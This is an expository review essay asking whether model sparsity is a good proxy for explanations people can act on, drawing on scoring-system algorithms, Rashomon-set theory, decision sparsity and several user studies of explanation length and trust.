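# Is Sparsity a Good Proxy for Explanations People Can Act On?

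## What sparsity measures and what people do with explanations

In statistics and machine learning, a model is sparse when it has few parts. A lender's model that predicts default from three facts about an applicant is sparser than one that uses three hundred. Banks, hospitals and courts now use predictive models to make or support decisions about people, and many of these models are too large for anyone to follow. Researchers in interpretable machine learning, which tries to make such models understandable, have long treated sparsity as a sign of a good model or a good explanation. Some also expect it to help people act. *Viewing the process of generating counterfactuals as a source of knowledge* (2023), a paper on explaining classifiers, gives the usual reasoning that explanations that change few things are easier to understand and "also more actionable", because the change is easier to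 carry out. This claim about people could hold for one kind of sparsity and one kind of action but fail for others.

### Four counts with one name

Researchers use the word "sparsity" for at least four different counts. A small loan example from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, separates three of them. An applicant rents a home, left education after high school and wants to borrow more than $10,000. The model predicts high risk. A simple points rule reproduces every prediction in the example:

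| Input variable | This applicant | Typical low-risk applicant | Points for this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | over $10,000 | $5,000 to $10,000 | 2 |
| Housing | rents | has a mortgage | 1 |
| Education | high school | bachelor's degree | 1 |

The rule classifies anyone with two or more points as high risk, and this applicant has four. It is a linear model, which multiplies each input variable (a recorded property of a case, such as age or income) by a weight and adds the results. It is also a scoring system, a sparse linear model whose weights are small whole numbers that a person can add by hand.

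Global sparsity is the number of input variables or terms in the whole model, which is three here. Decision sparsity is the number of input variables needed to explain one decision. Changing only the typical low-risk applicant's loan amount to the large loan already gives them two points. The loan amount alone is therefore enough to explain the refusal, so the decision sparsity is one.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. In the points rule, a smaller loan alone removes two points and leaves two, which is still high risk. To reverse the refusal, the applicant has to borrow less and also either get a mortgage or finish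 a degree, so the third count, the number of changes, is two.

So the same refusal can have a sparsity of three, one or two, and the shortest explanation is the most likely to mislead. The loan was large enough to cause the refusal, but an applicant who responds by asking for less will be refused again. Sun and colleagues' Sparse Explanation Value covers both the single sufficient cause and the two changes, and the difference between them matters a lot to anyone who wants to change the decision.

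Feature attribution has a similar problem. It scores how much each input variable contributed to a prediction, and SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods. In this example, the scores relative to the typical low-risk applicant are two, one and one. The ranking is correct, but without knowing the threshold, the applicant cannot work out which changes would be enough.

Counting changes also ignores their size. *NICE* (2021), a paper on generating counterfactual explanations, points out that advice to get a $200 raise is as sparse as advice to get a $10,000 raise. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that minimise the number of changes from methods that allow many changes as long as the total shift stays small. The number of changes can also depend on the method. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) explain one case from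 a credit dataset with four variants of their measure, and the explanations change three, two, three and one input variables. In the one-change explanation, the share of credit accounts never in arrears rises from 90% to 100%. Somebody who has already paid late cannot achieve that until the old accounts drop off the record.

The fourth count used to measure sparsity is the number of learned features active at once in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild another network's internal activations from a few features at a time. Each feature is a direction in those activations. The count can be low even when the SAE has learned an enormous number of features.

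### Why people expected few parts to help

The best-known argument comes from the psychology of memory. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven*, gathered experiments in which people could repeat back about seven items after one hearing. Recall depended much more on the number of items than on the information in each. People could repeat about nine binary digits or about five words drawn from a list of a thousand, though each word carried about ten times as much information as a digit. Miller called these units chunks. With practice, people can fit more into each chunk. The psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to regroup zeros and ones into larger numbers and could then repeat about forty binary digits.

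Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, describe how machine learning adopted this finding. If people can hold about seven items in mind, explanations should respect some such limit, which designers can impose by requiring sparsity. Later estimates are lower. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) puts the limit at three to five chunks and treats Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* cites experiments in which people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, regardless of its length. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit.

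Even a lower memory limit is weak support for sparse explanations, because these experiments test what people can recall once the material has gone, whereas people can look back at a printed rule. The number of input variables is also a poor guide to the number of chunks, since a chunk is whatever the reader already knows as a unit. A credit officer may take in "debt-to-income ratio" as one item, while an applicant has to keep track of two sums and a division. Miller himself suspected that the recurring sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

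Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of added length make an explanation harder to use. They recruited 900 people online and analyzed the 367 who passed the practice questions. Participants applied invented rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. Each extra line in a rule added about one second to the time people took to reach a correct answer, and each extra concept they had to work through added about six. People also took roughly eight to thirteen seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rule spelled out the same condition within a longer line. Accuracy showed no clear trend with any of these variations, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, so people took longer on harder rules instead of making more mistakes. But people made more mistakes when judging whether a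 change to one observation would alter the result than when working out the result itself. Applicants who want a different decision have to judge the effects of such changes.

A better argument for global sparsity, which doesn't depend on a theory of memory, is that people can check a short rule by hand. With the points table above, an applicant can redo the sum, notice that the lender has recorded the wrong housing status, and see that education affects the score. People don't do this by hand with three hundred terms. A short rule therefore improves simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output from the explanation. Checking the rule can reveal errors in the arithmetic or the data, but it can't settle whether education should earn a point.

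### Sparsity as a proxy

A proxy measure is a quantity that researchers can compute easily and use in place of the one they care about. In interpretable machine learning, researchers usually care about some benefit to a person, which is expensive to measure. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), an early attempt to set standards for the field, sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use. In the closest kind, for example, doctors make diagnoses with the system and researchers see whether they do better. A cheaper test gives lay people a simplified task. In the cheapest kind, researchers involve no people and compute a formal property of the model, such as its sparsity.

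The authors had reasons for allowing this last kind. Studies with people take time, money and ethical approval, some methods are too immature to justify a study, and some studies would be unethical to run. But they attached the condition that experiments with people must already have shown sparsity to be the right goal before anyone claims that a method is better because it is sparser. They also asked how anyone could compare a model that uses few input variables with one that relies on a few typical examples, since both are sparse but their parts have nothing in common.

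Few researchers seem to have met the condition. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) reported a study with people. That figure is probably too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and looked for phrases such as "user evaluation", so it would miss a paper whose abstract only mentions participants. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that about one in five had tested their methods with users. Suh and colleagues also found that many of the papers without user tests claimed or implied that their method was obviously clear because its explanations were concise. Those papers relied on the sparsity assumption without testing it.

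### What people do with an explanation

Actionability is how much an explanation enables a particular person to take an effective step that they would not otherwise have taken. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, counting only decisions that people would not have made without the insight. Counterfactual fidelity is how accurately an explanation predicts what the model would do if someone changed an input or an internal component. An explanation can have high counterfactual fidelity without being actionable. For example, "You would have got the loan if you were ten years older" may be perfectly accurate about the model but useless to the applicant.

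People want explanations for at least six purposes: to predict the model's behavior, override it, contest a decision, change their own situation, change the outcome in the world, or repair the model. These purposes require different information.

To predict a model's output, people need a rule that covers the cases they will meet. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests of explanations. In the first, people see an explanation and an input and predict the output. In the second, they also see the output and say what would have to change to get a different one. A scoring system suits both tests, but an attribution for one applicant may not help people predict the output for the next.

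A person who overrides a model needs grounds for thinking it is wrong about this case, and being able to predict its output does not provide them. A doctor might have such grounds after learning that the model has no access to something visible at the bedside. A short list of input variables makes such gaps easy to spot, but the list has to be in the doctor's own terms. Orgad and colleagues write that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs, and a display of which pixels mattered does not show this.

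Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what the model based it on, including factors that nobody can change. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) argue that explanations for contesting should be more complete and truer to the model, while advice on what to do next can be more selective. The two aims can conflict. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe a bank that keeps age out of its explanations because applicants cannot change their age. Leaving age out is sensible for advice, but it would also hide age discrimination from the applicant, who is best placed to complain about it.

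Recourse means changing one's own situation to get the desired prediction. The changes must be possible for that person, sufficient together, and still valid when the person applies again. Sparsity guarantees none of these conditions. In an example from *Improving Decision Sparsity*, a 21-year-old learns that 15 years of credit history instead of three would have secured the loan. That is a single change, but it would have required opening an account at age six. Wachter and colleagues themselves warned that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, and suggested giving people several different counterfactual explanations to choose from.

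Acting on advice may change a model's prediction without changing the real outcome. König and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may pass the screening but is just as infectious as before. To change the outcome, people need to know what causes it, and they cannot get that from a model that has learned only correlations, however few input variables it uses.

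The difference matters to applicants as well as to lenders and employers. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) considers an employer whose model favours job applicants with a master's degree or a busy record on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Rejected applicants could earn the degree or, with far less work, install a tool that posts automatic updates every day. But if many applicants use the tool, GitHub activity stops indicating skill, the employer retrains the model on the new data, and the people who installed the tool face rejection again. The degree teaches real skills, so the retrained model will probably still favour it. Both options involve one change, so counting changes does not distinguish between them.

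Developers repairing a model need to know which component or training data produces a fault, and what will happen if they alter it. Orgad and colleagues describe how to check an explanation by intervening on the component and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted and unrelated behaviour stays the same. They also want a comparison with ordinary methods, such as rewording the prompt or further training, because the explanation adds little if those methods produce the same fix.

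## Theory: accurate sparse models often exist but need not show what to change

Research on sparse models has advanced considerably, partly because sparsity is easy to compute. Algorithms can now find accurate scoring systems directly from data, and a theory explains why accurate sparse models often exist. Most of this work comes from computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University. These studies measure accuracy and computing time, so they can show that a sparse model sacrifices little of either, but not that it helps anyone act.

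### How an algorithm finds a scoring system

Experts have often built scoring systems by hand, or by fitting an ordinary statistical model and rounding its weights. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) describe RiskSLIM, an algorithm that searches for the best scoring system a dataset allows. It chooses whole-number weights from a small range, such as −5 to 5, that make this quantity as small as possible:

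(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of nonzero weights)

Here n is the number of cases, sᵢ is the total points for case i plus a constant, and yᵢ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The model converts a score into a risk with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), so a score of zero means 50%. The first term is the average logistic loss, which is close to zero for confident correct predictions and large for confident wrong ones. The second term adds a fixed penalty, C₀, for every line of the scoring system, so a line stays only if it improves the average loss by more than C₀. Neither term measures whether anyone can change a variable, or whether changing it would affect the outcome.

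Logistic loss alone is easy to minimise because it is bowl-shaped, so an algorithm can keep moving downhill. Requiring whole-number weights and adding a penalty for each line turns the task into a search through separate combinations of weights. With 20 input variables and 11 possible weights for each, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ combinations. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

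A common shortcut is to penalise the size of the weights instead of their number, which pushes small weights to zero, and then round the rest. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can distort a model, using weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which the penalty has already shrunk below the values that fit best. Rounding gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the model loses three variables and the first no longer has more weight than the second.

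RiskSLIM avoids checking every combination by using an approximation of the loss that is easier to compute. The loss is shaped like a bowl, so a flat plane that touches it at one point never rises above it. The algorithm computes many such planes and uses the highest one at each point as a lower bound on the loss. It divides the possible weights into regions and discards any region where even the lower bound is worse than the best scoring system found so far. Once no remaining region can contain a better system, the algorithm has proved that its best one is optimal.

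Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with an older method that had to solve the approximate problem exactly at every step. On artificial data with 50,000 cases and 20 variables, the older method stalled at its 86th step and still had a poor model after six hours. RiskSLIM came within 10% of the optimum in nine minutes and found the best score in just under four hours. Proof that a score is the best possible also helps designers, because if that score is too inaccurate, they know that their requirements are too strict and that a longer search won't help.

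FasterRisk drops the proof to run faster. It starts with fractional weights and adds one variable at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each stage. It then swaps single variables to collect other models that fit almost as well. Finally, it tries about 20 multipliers on each model's weights before rounding. Doubling the weights in the example above gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 after rounding, which preserves much more of the original. The table that converts points to risk undoes the multiplication, so the user still adds small whole numbers. On a loan dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, RiskSLIM hit the 15-minute time limit on every model with more than one line. FasterRisk finished within minutes, and its scores ranked cases more accurately.

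With a score from either algorithm, a user can redo the sum with different inputs and see exactly how the score's own output would change.

### Why noisy data often allow a short model

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that simple models usually predict less accurately than complex ones, a conflict he called the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the conflict is largely removed by another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often predict the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime.

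*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose average loss on the training data is within a chosen margin of the best model's. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in this set.

Their argument treats models as points in a space, with similar models close together. Suppose every good complex model has a simple model within a small distance of it, and the loss changes only gradually with distance. A large Rashomon set then has room for many separate balls of that radius, each containing at least one accurate simple model. Shallow decision trees, for example, can approximate many deeper ones. The paper gives an artificial example in which the simple models are a random sample from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 has at least a 99% chance of including one. If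 only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models to give the same chance.

Rudin's explanation for large Rashomon sets is noise, meaning that cases with identical recorded inputs can have different outcomes. Two borrowers with the same credit history may end up differently because one of them loses a job. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trace the effect in four steps:

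1. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample to the next.
2. Complex models fit accidents of the training sample and do worse on new cases.
3. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models comes close to the best one, and some of those are likely to be simpler still.

The FICO loan data fit this account. Seven methods, including logistic regression and an eight-layer neural network, predicted default with between 70% and 74% accuracy. A decision tree with seven leaves reached 72%. Rudin had found the same pattern when predicting manhole fires in New York, where complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could comment on the logistic regression models, and their comments helped correct the data and improve accuracy. The engineers could act on a readable model, but we can't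 tell from one project how much of the benefit came from having few variables.

The theory applies only under certain conditions. When a complicated rule fixes every outcome exactly, the Rashomon set can be extremely small. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues point out that this is usually the case when someone tries to explain an existing complex model, because the target is then the model's own output, which contains no noise. So the theory supports replacing a complex model with a sparse one, but gives no reason to expect a short summary of the complex model to be accurate. Semenova and colleagues also concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. As an indirect check, they suggest comparing several very different algorithms. If these perform about equally well, it is probably worth searching for a simple model.

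A "simple" model can also be longer than people expect, since Rudin counts any model that fits on a sheet of paper. In support, Rudin quotes the credit-scoring specialist Bruce Hoadley, who found that models with 27 variables performed no differently from models with 36. That shows 36 are unnecessary, but it is little evidence that five would be enough. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, particularly in extremely small models.

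### Equally good models can name different variables

Breiman also used the Rashomon effect to warn that if several models fit equally well, nobody can rely on any one of them to show how the data were produced. This is also true of short models.

Liu and colleagues publish the twelve best five-line scores that FasterRisk found for predicting whether a customer opens a bank account after a marketing call. The top three share four lines, which cover the time of year, the results of earlier calls and campaigns, and an interest rate. Only the fifth line differs. It is worth five points, more than any other line:

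| Fifth line | AUC on new data |
|---|---|
| Employment indicator above 5,100 | 0.770 |
| Employment variation rate below −1 | 0.770 |
| Interest rate above a second, higher threshold | 0.769 |

AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen customer who opened an account above one who did not. A manager given the first score would conclude that employment matters a great deal, but the third score does not include employment. The economic variables presumably moved together in these data, so a score can use one in place of another.

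The tenth score drops the line about the time of year and instead subtracts two points for calls to a landline. Its AUC is 0.765, almost as high as the best score's. The bank controls both when it calls and which phone it calls, so the two scores suggest different changes to its marketing, but neither shows that the change would win any customers.

On the FICO data, two longer models differ more in the variables they rely on. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues scrambled one input variable at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but did not change the loss of a two-layer additive model that was about as accurate. Of the three variables tested, the additive model relied most on the number of recent credit inquiries. One lender might therefore tell an applicant to pay down credit cards while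 another tells them to stop applying for credit, even though both predict default about equally well.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues see this variety as an opportunity, because users can choose the model that best fits what they already know. That is fair, but somebody has to supply the knowledge. When two models have the same length and accuracy, a user can't tell from those two measures which one gives better advice.

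### A cause and a marker

Choosing by sparsity can mislead even when one short model is clearly more accurate than the others. Suppose half of all patients take a treatment, T, and 85% of those who take it recover, compared with 15% of those who don't. The hospital's record of who took the treatment is wrong 20% of the time. The hospital also measures a blood marker, C, which changes as a result of recovery and correctly indicates 90% of the time whether a patient has recovered.

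The record of T matches the outcome, Y, in two situations. Either the record is right and the outcome follows the treatment (0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68), or both go the other way (0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03). Predicting recovery from the record is therefore right 71% of the time. The options compare as follows:

| Input variables | Accuracy | Average logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.69 |
| Recorded T | 71% | 0.60 |
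| C | 90% | 0.33 |
| C and recorded T | 90% | 0.29 |

Adding T to C does not improve accuracy. When the two disagree, C is right 79% of the time, so the model should follow C in every case. T slightly improves the predicted probabilities, which lowers the loss by about 0.03. RiskSLIM therefore selects C alone if the penalty per line is between about 0.03 and 0.37, or if the designer allows only one variable.

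The sparse model is the right choice for prediction, but it uses the marker, which is the wrong variable to act on, and leaves out the treatment. If a doctor gives a drug that moves the marker directly to its healthy value, the predicted chance of recovery rises from 10% to 90%, but the real chance stays the same. If the doctor persuades a patient to take the treatment, the real chance of recovery rises from 15% to 85%. The treatment also raises the chance of a healthy marker, and so of a good prediction, from 22% to 78%.

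Better records would help only partly. With perfect records, T would predict recovery correctly 85% of the time, still less often than C. The benefit of adding T would rise from about 0.03 to 0.10, so a designer who penalized each line by 0.05 would get a model that uses both variables.

Adding variables doesn't solve the problem either. With the original records, the best whole-number model containing both variables gives four points to C and two to T, so a reader could easily conclude that the marker matters twice as much as the treatment. But a doctor who knew that the treatment worked could at least find it in this model. The sparse model omits it because C makes it redundant for prediction.

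Rudin does not claim that sparse models reveal causes. For example, past crimes can help predict new ones without causing them. For causal questions, Rudin recommends separate methods, such as comparing people who match on almost everything except the variable of interest.

### Sparsity of a single decision

Sun and colleagues prefer decision sparsity to global sparsity because applicants rarely see a lender's whole model and mostly want to know about their own case. A model may use many variables even though one or two settle each decision, and those variables can differ from person to person.

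Their Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) compares the applicant with a reference, such as the typical low-risk applicant in the earlier points table. SEV⁻ is the fewest variables that must change from the applicant's values to the reference values to reverse a refusal, which was two in that table. SEV⁺ is the fewest that must change from the reference values to the applicant's to produce a refusal, which was one. A restricted version of SEV⁻ holds some variables fixed, such as age.

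One of Liu and colleagues' scores for the FICO data can serve as an example. It has seven lines but only five input variables, because some variables have two thresholds. The applicant and reference below are invented:

| Input variable | Points | Applicant | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside credit score | 2 if 78 or less, 2 more if 70 or less | 68 (4 points) | 80 (0) |
| Time since last credit inquiry | 2 if under a month | under a month (2) | 5 months (0) |
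| Average age of accounts | 2 if 60 months or less | 50 months (2) | 85 months (0) |
| Share of available credit in use | −2 if 37% or less | 60% (0) | 20% (−2) |
| Accounts never in arrears | 2 if 85% or less | 95% (0) | 97% (0) |
| Total | | 8 | −2 |

The applicant's eight points mean an 85% risk of default. Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 50%. Four points mean a 59% risk and two mean 41%, so the applicant has to lose six points. No single change is enough, because the largest, to the outside credit score, removes only four. Changing that score and any one of the next three variables in the table removes six, so SEV⁻ is two. SEV⁺ is also two, because the reference needs six more points to be refused.

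Every two-change explanation includes the outside credit score, which the applicant cannot directly set to 80. If the lender holds that score fixed, the restricted SEV rises to three, because the applicant must wait after the last inquiry, use less credit and have older accounts. If account age is also fixed, no combination is enough. In this case, the shortest explanations are the hardest to act on. The calculation treats the variables as independent, although using less credit would probably raise the outside score.

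Sun and colleagues found that SEVs were usually low for common types of model, including models with many variables. They also developed ways to train models with lower SEVs without losing accuracy. But *Improving Decision Sparsity* explains that an SEV tends to be lower when the reference is further from the applicant, because each change is then larger. A distant reference is also why the 21-year-old in the earlier example got impossible advice.

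They therefore added two criteria. Closeness requires the reference to be near the applicant, and credibility requires the changed profile to be common among people who get the favourable decision. One method groups approved applicants into clusters and compares each refused applicant with the centre of the nearest cluster. Another uses every approving leaf of a decision tree as a reference. With this second method, a single change is enough whenever the other answer to at least one question on the applicant's path leads directly to an approving leaf. An SEV of one may therefore reflect the shape of the tree, and the change may still be difficult to make.

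Both criteria rule out some strange advice, but neither accounts for causation. In the treatment example, the sparsest explanation of a poor prognosis is a single change to marker C. This explanation is also credible, because healthy values of C are common among patients who recover. But changing the marker directly would not make a patient more likely to recover.

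## Experiments that vary how much of a model people see

It is hard to test whether a shorter model helps people, because models of different lengths usually make different predictions. If people do better with the shorter one, its predictions may have been better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) by giving people the same predictions and varying only what they saw of the model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

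### Apartment prices with two variables or eight

Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, estimated the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The researchers randomly gave people a linear model that used either two of these facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and either showed or hid its weights. Another group had no model. The two models were almost equally accurate, and their predictions for the ordinary apartments were identical when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

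In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments. Then, for each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The first guess tests simulatability, and the final estimate shows how closely people follow the model.

As the researchers expected, people who saw the two-variable model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. Some had apparently learned the weights, which were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. In a pilot for a later experiment, people in this group estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction, and their estimates were closer to that prediction than other people's were.

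But understanding the model better did not lead them to follow it more closely on ordinary apartments. Their final estimates were about as far from the model's predictions as those of people who had the eight-variable model with hidden weights. The researchers recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller one. Following the model more closely would have helped, because people's own estimates were less accurate than its predictions.

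People who saw all eight weights were the least able to guess the model's predictions, strayed furthest from those predictions and made the largest errors in estimating prices. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result appeared in both of the first two experiments. It is the best evidence here for global sparsity. Designers who show people the weights should probably show only a few, although people estimated prices about as accurately when the weights were hidden as when they saw two.

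The last two apartments tested whether people could override the model when it was badly wrong. Because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, it prices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the weights corrected this error less than people who did not. The number of variables had no strong effect. The other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had actually been sold, and people without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one.

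The later experiments tried to find out why visible weights made this error harder to correct:

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did people who saw the weights correct the large error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

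Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the harm. The weights may distract people from the apartment, or people who can work out the model's high prediction may keep their own estimates close to it. The fourth experiment left out the step in which people guessed the prediction, and the harm still appeared, so the second cause cannot be the whole explanation. A red message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed most of the harm, which fits the first cause. The researchers call the first cause information overload, which seems a strong term because the fourth experiment used only the two-variable model. Perhaps people checked the sum but didn't consider whether it made sense for this apartment.

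So the harm came from showing the weights, not from the number of variables. These experiments weaken the argument that a short list of variables should make it easy to see what a model ignores, though they are not evidence against sparse models. The model used only two variables, neither of which was the number of bedrooms, yet people who saw the weights were less likely to correct for the omission. Unlike the participants, who were trying to price an apartment, the researchers were looking for a failure, and they did use the weights to find one. They noticed that the model overvalued bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments accordingly, which would have been harder with a hidden model.

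The result might also depend on these particular models. People with the two-variable model could see six facts that it ignored, so they may have thought it crude. The eight-variable model subtracted money for each additional room to adjust for the overlap between the number of rooms and the number of bedrooms, which may have looked like a mistake.

### More rules and more concepts

The apartment experiments compared only two lengths. Lage and colleagues varied length in several ways and found that new concepts slowed participants more than extra lines did. Each additional food or medicine that a line recommended slowed them by about two seconds, while repeating the same condition in different lines had no statistically significant effect.

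People were also slower when a concept had its own name and definition, so shortening a rule set by replacing long conditions with newly defined terms may make it slower to use.

Length did not clearly affect accuracy, but the type of question did. In the experiment on length, when people had to judge the effect of a change instead of working out the result, their odds of answering correctly were about 76% lower with medicines and 82% lower with food. Correct answers to these questions also took 14 to 21 seconds longer, while cutting eight lines from the rules would have saved only eight or nine seconds. For someone who wants to know what to change, the difficulty of reasoning about changes may therefore matter more than the length of the rule.

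People also rated the explanations that took longer as harder to use. Lage and colleagues warn that pay may partly explain these ratings, since online workers who finish faster earn more per hour.

Longer lists of concepts reduced accuracy when people had to check each concept against a picture. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied explanations of an image classifier that recognises types of scene. These explanations add up weights for concepts, which are things visible in the picture. For example, a bed counts towards "bedroom" and a coffee table counts against it. One explanation of a bedroom photo used 37 concepts.

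The researchers recruited 125 people and gave them either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or a set of example images. People with concept explanations marked which concepts they could see in each picture. The researchers then added up the weights of the marked concepts to see which of four scenes scored highest:

| Concepts in the explanation | Concepts recognised, of those present | Median time per image | Correct scene scored highest |
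|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

People spent about 1.4 seconds on each concept when there were 32, compared with 2.2 seconds when there were eight, so they may have missed more in the longer list because they were hurrying. Missing more concepts did not make their final answers noticeably worse, perhaps because each concept matters less in a long list. The shorter list therefore saved time and improved recognition, but it didn't help people predict the classifier's output. People who saw example images instead chose the right scene 60% of the time and needed only 11.6 seconds.

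Ramaswamy and colleagues also showed people how accurately explanations of different lengths matched the classifier, and asked which they preferred. About 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Some existing methods use hundreds, so the researchers recommend staying below 32. That is a reasonable warning about very long lists, but most people didn't want the shortest list either. Only about 12% chose four concepts, and some people said they would accept more concepts for a more accurate explanation.

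### A control with no information

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed some participants random numbers presented as an explanation, a control that few studies of explanations include. The 796 participants compared two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in real use. Both models were tested on New York listings, but one was trained on Los Angeles listings, so the other was always the correct choice.

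A bar chart for each model showed the most important input variables for one listing, using 1 to 19 bars. The importance scores came from lasso, ridge, SHAP or random numbers. Lasso and ridge are both linear models, but lasso sets many weights to zero, which produces global sparsity, while ridge makes the weights smaller but keeps them.

The researchers also used two versions of the data, called dense and sparse. Here "sparse" describes the data, not the length of the explanation. The dense version had 19 numerical variables with every value filled in. The sparse version added eight more variables, six of which were categories coded as zeros and ones.

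| Source of the scores | Correct choices, dense data | Correct choices, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random numbers cannot help anyone choose the better model, so participants probably reached 60.2% because the display also showed each model's error on the listing. The model with the smaller error was the right choice for five of the ten dense listings and six of the ten sparse ones. Anyone who ignored the bars and picked the smaller error would score 50% and 60%, almost exactly what the researchers observed. Participants had been instructed not to do this, and Dinu and colleagues say that only another experiment could confirm this explanation.

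SHAP's 69.5% on the sparse data is almost 20 percentage points better than guessing but only about nine points better than the random numbers used as a control. Across both versions of the data, lasso scored 54.2% and the random numbers 54.8%, so the model with fewer variables gave people no visible advantage over them.

The number of bars also made no detectable difference. Dinu and colleagues present this as a challenge to the apartment experiments, in which people could simulate the shorter model more easily. But the tasks are different. People can know how a model calculates a price without knowing whether the price is right, and the apartment experiments found much the same thing when people had to correct the model's errors.

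### Longer rules can be more convincing

Designers may also want short explanations because they expect people to accept them more readily. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) tested this in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* by showing online workers pairs of rules, usually a short one and a long one that covered a similar number of cases. The workers said which rule seemed more plausible but did not have to use either.

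The mushroom rules show why the answer could differ from what is most useful. One algorithm found that every foul-smelling mushroom in the data was poisonous. Another found an equally accurate rule with five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Each rule covered more than 2,100 mushrooms. The first is much easier to apply in a forest, but the second gives a fuller description and may sound more expert.

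In 1,002 judgments, people tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities, with correlations between length and plausibility of 0.37 and 0.20. For rules about traffic accidents and films, the correlations were close to zero. People did not prefer shorter rules on any of the four subjects.

Part of this preference may come from misreading the word "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, a guest need only be one or the other. A reader who understands a rule this way will think each new condition makes it cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer or the same number. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants and added test questions in which one rule contained conditions that could not both be true. With these questions, 31% of people failed the entry quiz on cities and 44% failed the one on mushrooms,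 compared with 11% and 13% before. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules about cities disappeared, but the correlation for mushrooms was still 0.28.

Many people therefore could not reliably read a rule with only a few conditions. Counting the conditions would not have revealed this problem, and rewording the rule might fix it without removing any conditions.

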